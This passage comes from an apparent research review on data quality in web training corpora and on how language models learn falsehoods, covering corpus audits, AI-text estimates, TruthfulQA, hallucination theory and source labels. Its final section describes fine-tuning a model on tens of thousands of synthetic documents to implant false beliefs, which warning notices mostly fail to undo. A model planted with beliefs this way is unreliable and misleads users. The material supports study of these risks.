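People who audit a corpus by hand have to repeat the work for the next crawl. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tried to make the work reusable. They gave an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, read-only access to the Slovak portion of FineWeb2. The agent could count and search freely but could read at most 300 documents per run, and it had to write a rule for each problem it found. A native speaker then labelled documents matching each rule, without seeing their web addresses or knowing why they had been selected.

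A document counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or if it was junk, such as link spam or incoherent machine-generated text. Three runs produced seven rules, some of which overlap:

| What the rule selects | Share of documents | Judged defective | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free web-hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 (.74) | .51–.88 |
| Adult spam made of jumbled phrases | 0.39% | 16 of 19 (.84) | .62–.94 |
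| Adult keyword spam outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 (.83) | .55–.95 |
| Translated articles on "slo." subdomains | 0.28% | 1 of 14 (.07) | .01–.31 |
| Adult pages that repeat search terms | 0.20% | 20 of 20 (1.00) | .84–1.00 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 (.81) | .60–.92 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 (.53) | .31–.74 |
| Random control | – | 2 of 25 (.08) | .02–.25 |

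The largest finding was a content farm, a network of sites that publish masses of automatically generated pages to attract visitors from search engines. It had 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 hosts, whose names were built from Slovak phrases like "how to get rich". The pages combined fragments of finance glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers, sometimes changing language partway through.

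These pages were long, averaging 1,011 words against 438 for the corpus as a whole. Their share of the words is their share of the documents multiplied by their relative length:

5.32% × 1,011 ÷ 438 = 12.3%

A model trains on tokens, so the share of words is the better measure of the farm's weight in training. But both figures count every page on the two hosting domains, and the native speaker accepted 5 of the 19 sampled pages. If that sample is typical, defective pages from these domains make up about 3.9% of the corpus, with a range of 2.7% to 4.7%.

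Stricter filtering would not have removed most of the farm's pages. They had an average language score of 0.98, and the deduplication step found no near-copies of them. Šuppa and colleagues tested tighter limits on both measures and also required three other language identifiers to agree that a page was Slovak. About 87% of the farm would still have passed, compared with 52% of the other documents. A rule based on two domain names works far better, but someone has to notice the farm before they can write it.

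The farm's share also varied widely by crawl date. It was almost absent before 2022, made up 38.7% of one crawl from early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39% by the last crawl in the corpus, in 2024. An auditor who sampled only the newest crawl would probably have missed it.

The labels did not support the agent's finding about "slo." subdomains. The agent had described a network of apparently hijacked sites that carried health and lifestyle articles translated in bulk from Russian, and had called much of the content pseudo-medical. The native speaker judged only one of 14 documents defective, about the same rate as in the random control. This is largely because the labelling instructions counted a decent translation as good text and did not cover accuracy. The speaker also assigned most of these labels before Šuppa and colleagues clarified that a fluent page can be junk if it exists only to place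 links. The articles make up 0.28% of the documents but 3.22% of the words. Whether their medical claims are true remains unknown.

This kind of audit is cheap, at less than $3 per run. The finished rules checked all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, using information the pipeline had already stored. Having a language model classify every document would have cost at least $12,000. The agent's freedom to explore was not essential. When the same model just read the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, for $1.03, it found one more valid rule than the best agent run. Native speakers were the scarcer resource, since one person supplied all the labels. The audit also does not show how many defects both the agent and the samples missed.

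### Spam phrases in Chinese corpora

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, audited Chinese corpora by counting phrases instead of judging documents. They trained a tokenizer on a small sample of each corpus using byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text. If thousands of pages repeat an advertising slogan, the slogan ends up as a single token. A language model then used web search results to sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of "pollution". On tokens that experts had already labelled, the model agreed with the experts 97% of the time.

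The polluted share in 11 open corpora, or in their Chinese portions, ranged from 0.50% to 83.38%:

| Corpus | Polluted share | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | Adult content, 76.10% |
| mC4 | 25.41% | Gambling, 23.17% |
| HPLT | 4.95% | Adult content, 1.95% |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | Gambling, 2.45% |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35% | Anomalous phrases, 1.73% |
| ROOTS | 2.02% | Anomalous phrases, 1.79% |
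| WanJuan | 0.75% | Anomalous phrases, 0.33% |
| MAP-CC | 0.69% | Anomalous phrases, 0.38% |
| SkyPile | 0.61% | Anomalous phrases, 0.42% |
| CCI3 | 0.55% | Anomalous phrases, 0.37% |
| WuDao | 0.50% | Anomalous phrases, 0.31% |

These percentages are shares of the tokens that have at least three Chinese characters, not of pages or of all the text. Most common Chinese words have one or two characters, so the audit leaves out much of ordinary prose but counts slogans such as "watch online", which has four characters in Chinese. For example, a corpus might contain a news article of 1,000 tokens, 50 of them long enough to count, and a spam page of 200 tokens, 150 of them long enough. The polluted share would be 75%, because 150 of the 200 counted tokens are spam, although the spam page is only half of the pages and has about 17% of all the tokens.

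The categories are also broad. "Pollution" includes the name of the game *Honor of Kings*, which could appear in a good article, and fragments such as "one's own little". Such fragments are the largest part of what remains in the cleaner corpora, so a score of 0.50% may reflect very little harmful text. But adult and gambling phrases are so dominant in OSCAR and mC4 that the choice of categories hardly matters there.

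In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, 98.7% of OSCAR's lines were correct when each language was weighted by size. That audit used an older release and covered many languages. It also defined quality differently, counting an advertisement for pornography in fluent Chinese as a correct line of Chinese. A corpus can therefore score nearly perfectly under that definition even if another audit would classify most of it as polluted.

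Unfiltered Chinese web text is also heavily polluted. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text in each February's Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. The polluted share was 35% in 2021, about 62% in 2022 and 2023, 35% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 79.52% in 2026. Classification errors would change these figures by less than two percentage points. The swings probably reflect changes in which sites the crawler reached as well as changes in the Chinese web.

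Cleaning greatly reduces pollution. CulturaX combines text from mC4 and OSCAR, the two most polluted corpora in the table, but further filtering reduces its polluted share to only 3.36%. A stricter version of ChineseWebText cuts the share from 2.35% to 0.50%. But a fixed list of banned phrases would soon be out of date. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus, and gambling sites in particular keep changing their names.

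The method does not carry over to English. English puts spaces between words, so the tokenizer finds single words such as "casino" instead of whole slogans. In a trial on Common Crawl, the vocabulary contained 76,404 polluted tokens for Chinese and 413 for English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap does not mean English text is cleaner. Comparing languages would require a definition of bad text that works equally well in each, and these audits do not have one.

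### How much of the text machines wrote

The Slovak farm gives a minimum for the amount of machine-generated text in one filtered corpus. A broader estimate for the raw crawl comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, in which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. Excluding pages with very little text, they estimate that language models wrote or edited text on about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

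Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that machines wrote. If θ is the true share, then

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English pages, and in tests it caught about 72.5% of machine-written English text. If it flags 27% of a set of English pages, correcting for these errors gives a true machine-written share of (0.27 − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%. The full analysis combines two detectors and allows for error rates that differ by type of page.

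The estimated share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second number is less certain because the detector caught only 36% of the machine text in non-English tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests did not include. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on government and university sites. It was highest on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses.

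Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower estimate in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They ran the same main detector on English pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%, without correcting for errors. Correction would raise that share only to about 13%, assuming a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the share of their pre-ChatGPT pages that the detector flagged. The rest of the gap presumably comes from which pages each team included and how strict the threshold for flagging was. For now, any estimate from a tenth to a third of English pages is defensible.

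Newer pages have higher rates of AI-generated text. Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, which published the study. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used pages from the Internet Archive and estimated a similar share, about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025.

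None of these numbers applies directly to a training corpus. A corpus that pools a decade of crawls contains a smaller share of recent pages than the latest crawl. Filters could raise or lower the share of machine-written text, since they remove a lot of spam but favour the tidy, fluent prose that language models produce. There is little evidence on how much of this text survives filtering, and the Slovak audit is one of the few that counted even part of it.

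### How much of the text is false

The forum reply that recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs would pass every audit described so far, because it is coherent prose in the right language, written by a person and free of gambling slogans. It would count as good text under the Slovak guidelines. There appears to be no published estimate of the share of false statements in a filtered web corpus.

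The closest measurement is of English Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random and had an AI system search the encyclopedia for passages that contradicted them. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. In one contradiction they found, an article says a French nobleman received a dukedom in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title 23 years earlier.

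The 3.3% is a minimum for contradictions, because the system may have missed some. It doesn't measure how many facts are false. At least one of two conflicting passages is wrong, but the sampled fact may be the correct one, and a false claim that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts isn't counted. Forums and advice sites probably contain more errors than Wikipedia, but the study can't be used to estimate how many more. The contradictions also affect the tests used to check models. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark built from Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported conflict with another Wikipedia passage.

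It is also unclear whether machine-written text has made the web less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues compared the rate of incorrect statements in monthly samples of new pages with each month's share of AI text and found no significant correlation (−0.19, *p* = 0.27). With only 33 months of data, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also compares whole months, so it does not show whether AI-written pages contain more errors than human-written ones.

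Auditing a corpus directly for truth would be slow but statistically no harder than the other audits. If about 3% of the claims in a corpus were false, checking some 1,100 random claims would estimate that rate to within one percentage point. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 190 hours. Ten minutes may be too little for a medical or legal claim, which can need a specialist, and some claims have no agreed answer. By comparison, Kreutzer and colleagues report that an English speaker could label 100 well-formed English sentences for language in under two minutes, which helps explain why auditors have checked language much more often than truth. An average for the whole corpus would also be of limited use to a hospital, because it could hide a high error rate in infant care, just as mC4's average hid the state of its Shona text.

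## How models learn from contradictory and wrong answers

Nobody has measured how much of a filtered corpus is false, but we can work out what a model learns from any given share of false pages. Suppose that, of the pages that say how a baby should sleep, 70% wrongly recommend the stomach and 30% recommend the back. The real share of wrong pages is surely lower today, but a lopsided example makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

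### Why training reproduces the frequencies

Let *p*(*y*) be the share of pages that give the answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. Each page with that answer adds a penalty of −log *q*(*y*), so the average penalty is

*L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*)

Training makes *L* as small as possible, while the probabilities *q*(*y*) have to add up to 1. To find the minimum, add a term λ(Σ *q*(*y*) − 1) for this constraint and set the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*) to zero:

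−*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) + λ = 0, so *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/λ

The shares *p*(*y*) also add up to 1, so λ must be 1 and *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*). The model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the pages. The formula has terms for how often people wrote an answer and how probable the model makes it, but none for whether the answer is true.

In the infant sleep example, the average penalties look like this:

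| Probability of "stomach" | Probability of "back" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

The model in the last row would be the safest for parents, but it has by far the highest penalty. Further training on the same pages would push it back towards 70% for the stomach.

The model's answers depend on both its probabilities and how the software around it chooses a token. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model gives the wrong advice 70% of the time. Many products use a setting called temperature to favour likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "stomach" rises from 70% to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. If the software always chooses the most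 likely token, the model is wrong every time, even though 30% of the pages it trained on were right. The same method helps when most pages are right, since a correct answer on 60% of the pages becomes the model's answer every time.

The derivation assumes a model flexible enough, and trained long enough, to match the frequencies. It applies to each context separately, so *p*(*y*) is the share of answer *y* among pages that begin with the same text.

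### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

To test whether real models learn wrong answers from their training text, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model gives it because that answer is likely in the training text. When asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help.

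The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Replies such as "no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could raise its score by avoiding questions. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, but on this one they generally did worse. In one model family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The derivation suggests that this happens because a larger model can match the frequencies in its training text more closely, and people often write about the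 superstition.

Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the 58% is not an error rate for ordinary questions. The filtering also means that some of the remaining failures may come from unusual phrasing rather than imitation.

The results also describe an earlier generation of models, most of which had no further training to make them truthful. The trend with size has not held up. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up study in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that later training has also reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Because the questions and answers have been online for five years, a high score today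 could partly come from training on them.

### Scattered and coherent errors

Models are often right even about subjects where the web is unreliable, partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose 40% of pages give the correct date of a battle and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong dates. Each wrong date appears on 10% of pages, so a model that always gives the most likely answer is right every time, although most of the pages are wrong. If the 60% had all copied the same wrong date, the model would give that date instead.

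A coherent error is a set of wrong answers that all follow one consistent rule. One example is the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, which people often give for the same reason.

In the battle example, the model only matches how often each answer appears in its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training gives correct answers any advantage beyond their frequency. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they followed a false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

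Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. This is misleading when an error can take many forms. If a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half among ten wrong ones, the correct answer wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, although the model has only matched the frequencies. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that his error generator could produce:

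share = *P*(correct) ÷ [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The results were:

| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Share, coherent rule | Random errors, single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
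| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, a real but modest advantage. The figure was 59.4% for a second corpus at the same model size. The smallest models spread a lot of probability over answers that never appeared in training, which lowers the correct answer's share even when the corpus contains no errors. Their very low scores therefore don't mean that they favoured errors.

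The correct answer had no advantage over the coherent rules in these corpora at any model size. Its share fell slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and models assign more probability to shorter texts. Among solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%. Random and coherent errors also had different effects when the models wrote their own solutions, always outputting the most likely token. At the largest of these sizes, models trained with random errors solved 53% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 36%.

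Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When 70% of the solutions followed the false rule, as in the infant sleep example, the smallest model rated the false solution as more likely in 85% of the test pairs. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would have done so in all of them. Random errors had much less effect, even when they far outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a 36% share, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

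The effect of wrong answers seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In a further experiment, a digit visible in each problem determined the wrong answer. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with between 54% and 57% when the errors were unpredictable. The models may only have become less sure of the correct answer, which still had 65% of the probability when compared with the one wrong answer that the pattern predicted.

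The finding on coherent errors had one exception. A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, and left the rest of the working correct, lost to the correct answer, which held 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it is still unclear which consistent errors a model will resist.

The paper's title refers to the idea that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress. One set of rules covers every correct solution, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. Two experiments seemed to support this idea, but Krestnikov has withdrawn both as evidence. The first replaced one false rule with several. With two false rules, the correct solution won 79% of single comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The two false rules had split the probability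 of a false solution between them. The second made a single false rule more complicated by increasing the number of constants in it from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% against all the answers the rule could have produced.

These results come from small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. There is less evidence from ordinary text. In one test, he replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models rated the true paragraph as more likely in only 46% to 49% of cases, so they did not filter out this coherent error either.

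### Inferring how reliable a writer is

Models can also do better than the overall frequencies because the text before an answer contains clues about who is writing. Suppose that a fifth of the pages about infant sleep come from careful writers, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest from careless ones, who are right 15% of the time. Overall, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of the pages are right, as before. Now suppose that a page cites a clinical trial before giving its advice, and that careful writers do this ten times as often as careless ones. The probability that the writer is careful rises to

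(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.71

The probability of the correct advice is then 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.15, or about 69%. The model is still matching frequencies, but now those of pages that cite trials, most of which give the correct answer.

Joshi and colleagues proposed that a model groups writers with similar habits into "personas", infers from the context which persona is writing, and continues in that persona's manner. Reliable writers on different subjects may share features such as a formal style, which would let a model treat them as one group.

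In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, on truthful answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automatic grader rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead cut the share to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

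The correct answer to many TruthfulQA questions is "no", so a model can improve its score by learning to answer "no" without becoming more truthful in general. On 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clear effect there too, lowering the score to 31%.

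Joshi and colleagues trained small models on artificial arithmetic equations labelled with made-up authors. In one corpus, some authors were reliable on every type of operation and others on none. A model trained on this corpus could predict whether an author would be right about an operation it had never seen that author use. In the other corpus, each author was right about different operations. A model trained on it could not make this prediction consistently, even though the corpus contained correct equations of every type. Correct pages may therefore be of limited use to a model if their writers have nothing else in common.

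The experiments don't show which features a model uses to recognise a reliable writer. If it relies on formal style, it will also treat a well-written page with false advice as reliable, as well as a forum reply that another model has rewritten in an encyclopedic style.

### Truth encodings inside models

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. In many models, researchers have found a direction in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones, which they call a linear truth encoding. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes how training could produce one without any labels for truth.

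Their explanation assumes that false statements tend to occur together. A writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first statement as false can therefore predict the second one better, which lowers its training penalty. In an idealised setting where a pair of statements is either all true (with probability ρ) or all random, the saving in bits is

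*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the pairs are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model in the experiments developed a truth encoding. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training data and developed the encoding after about 7,500.

To check the assumption on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This only weakly supports the assumption, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled false.

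Ravfogel and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The model was 4.55 times less likely to give the right answer after two false sentences than after true ones. They could partly undo this effect by shifting the model's internal activations in the direction associated with true statements. A parent who begins a question with several mistaken claims about infant sleep may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks it without them.

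In the simplified experiments, "true" only means the most common answer in the training data. If 70% of pages recommended the stomach, an encoding of this kind would presumably classify that advice as true. It could help a model recognise an uncommon falsehood, but not one that most writers believe.

### Labelling sources

If models can infer a writer's reliability from clues in the text, naming the source should make this easier. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*). They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements about which alias stood for whom. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements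 with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the same data, and statements with the second never did.

The model then trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags, but without questions that could show which were reliable. In later tests, its answers drew more on the new statements with the first tag. It had learned to take in more from the source that had proved reliable, even though only a meaningless string identified that source.

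The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It did not hold when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias. In that case, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

Labels had a much larger effect in a study of how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, adding the junk cut the amount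 of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20.

Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 encounters per fact, training on the labelled text worked as well as training on junk-free text had with 100. The model learned from the data, without being told, that the text after this token was worth storing. The researchers suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each web page. This would take little work, since corpora such as FineWeb2 already record where each page came from.

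The evidence that domain names would protect a model from false claims is weaker. The junk biographies did not contradict the useful ones, so the experiment shows only that labels help a model store useful facts when most of the text is useless. Highly repetitive junk did no damage, but a false claim can do harm because thousands of pages repeat it. The experiment with aliases did involve contradictions, but the effect was small. A domain name also covers everything on a site, so the false reply about choking and a correct reply below it would carry the same label. Marking individual documents as false or fictional raises separate problems.

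### Errors from clean data

Even a model trained on text with no false statements would make some errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot infer such a fact from other facts, so it can learn the fact only if the training text contains it.

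The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated for the same reason that it makes them match frequencies. If a model is systematically overconfident, lowering its confidence reduces the penalty, so training tends to lower it.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's estimate that the probability of the next observation being new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If half of all posts about lunch in the training data state a fact that appears nowhere else in it, then about half of future posts will state facts that are not in the data. A calibrated model must therefore give about half its probability to unseen statements about lunch. Far more of these are false than true, and nothing in the data distinguishes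 the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements among those the model generates satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and *F*/*H* is the ratio of true facts to plausible false ones. For any other failure probability δ, the last two terms become 3*F*/(*H*δ) and √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*). Setting δ to 0.01 gives a coefficient of 300 in the first and slightly less than 7 in the second.

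Suppose that there are 100 million posts about lunch, that half of them state a fact found nowhere else, that *C* is 0.05 and that there are a million plausible false lunches for each true one. The hallucination rate is then at least

0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.0007 = 0.449

so about 45% of the lunches the model describes would be invented.

The proof assumes an unchanging world, at most one such fact per document, and unseen facts that are all equally likely to be true. It covers only text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

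Cleaning a corpus can increase this kind of error. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates, which can leave only one copy of a fact in the corpus. A little-known drug interaction, for example, could end up on a single page.

The theorem explains fewer errors than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training data. Published books and articles usually appear many times, so invented references, including legal citations, need another explanation. One possibility is that the model doesn't have enough capacity to store every title.

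A model can also avoid these errors by abstaining when it is uncertain, so hallucinations are not inevitable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes. But most benchmarks penalise abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

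To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average.

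## Jokes, satire and fiction read as fact

Jokes, satire and fiction mislead only readers who miss what kind of text they are reading. Someone who posts the wrong date for a battle usually believes it, but a parent who writes that her daughter sleeps hanging from the curtain rail like a bat is joking and expects her readers to know that. A language model can go wrong with jokes, satire and fiction in either training or retrieval.

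### What marks a text as a joke

People rarely rely on the words alone to recognise a joke. Text extraction removes many of the other signals:

| Signal | Example on the forum page | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Site and section | A section called "Parenting humour" | Usually gone from the text, though the corpus may record the web address separately |
| Layout and images | A photograph of a toy bat | Gone |
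| Votes | 400 upvotes | Usually gone |
| Replies | "Mine prefers the chandelier" | Kept only if the software treats comments as content |
| Wording | An absurd comparison | Kept |
| Shared knowledge | Babies can't hang from rails | Never on the page |

Later filters can also remove signs that a post is a joke. Forum users often mark sarcasm by typing "/s" after a post, but C4's filter deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. The filter deletes the joke too if the "/s" is on the same line, but if the "/s" is on its own line, the filter deletes only the marker and leaves the joke as a plain statement.

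A model can make up for some of these losses by drawing on other training text. Descriptions of what babies can and can't do help with the curtain rail example, but other text helps much less with deadpan satire about a subject few people have written about seriously.

### Training on documents that carry a warning

One possible remedy is to keep a label, such as "satire", at the top of each page. The closest test of this idea is an experiment on false claims in general. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly training could make a model treat a false claim as true. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model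 from Meta, to predict the text.

The 24 claims fell into four groups by plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
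- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The fine-tuned models also applied the claims. One model, trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, was tested on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers also told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. The models usually stuck to the false claim unless it was egregious. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work.

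In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues report a test in which every synthetic document opened with a notice that it was false. The short version described the document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false statements. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the notices, since it cited them and recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked it directly whether they were trustworthy.

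This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a model matches the frequencies in each context separately, since a model that did this perfectly would make the false claim only after a notice. But making the claim everywhere would have barely increased the training loss, because all the synthetic documents carried the notice and few of the C4 pages can have discussed the same subject.

One kind of label did work, an instruction that described the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers trained a model on chats containing this instruction. When they tested the model without it, the model's answers no longer agreed with the false claims. The same instruction was only partly effective in documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats changed how the model behaves when it plays a role, but not how it ordinarily answers.

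Rewriting the documents to credit famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made almost no difference, although replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened some of the effects. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models learned more from a reliable source, but the training data had shown which source was reliable. A satirical site's name may help a model only if the model has learned from other text what the name implies.

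These results come from fine-tuning, which differs from pretraining. Half of the documents in each run supported a single false claim. Those documents averaged about 500 tokens and totaled 20 million, which would be one token in every 750,000 in a corpus the size of FineWeb. The false claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than the number that repeat most jokes on the web. In pretraining, a joke also competes with serious pages on the same subject. The experiment therefore shows that a warning label can fail, but not how often it would fail in a mixed corpus.

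### How models keep famous fiction apart

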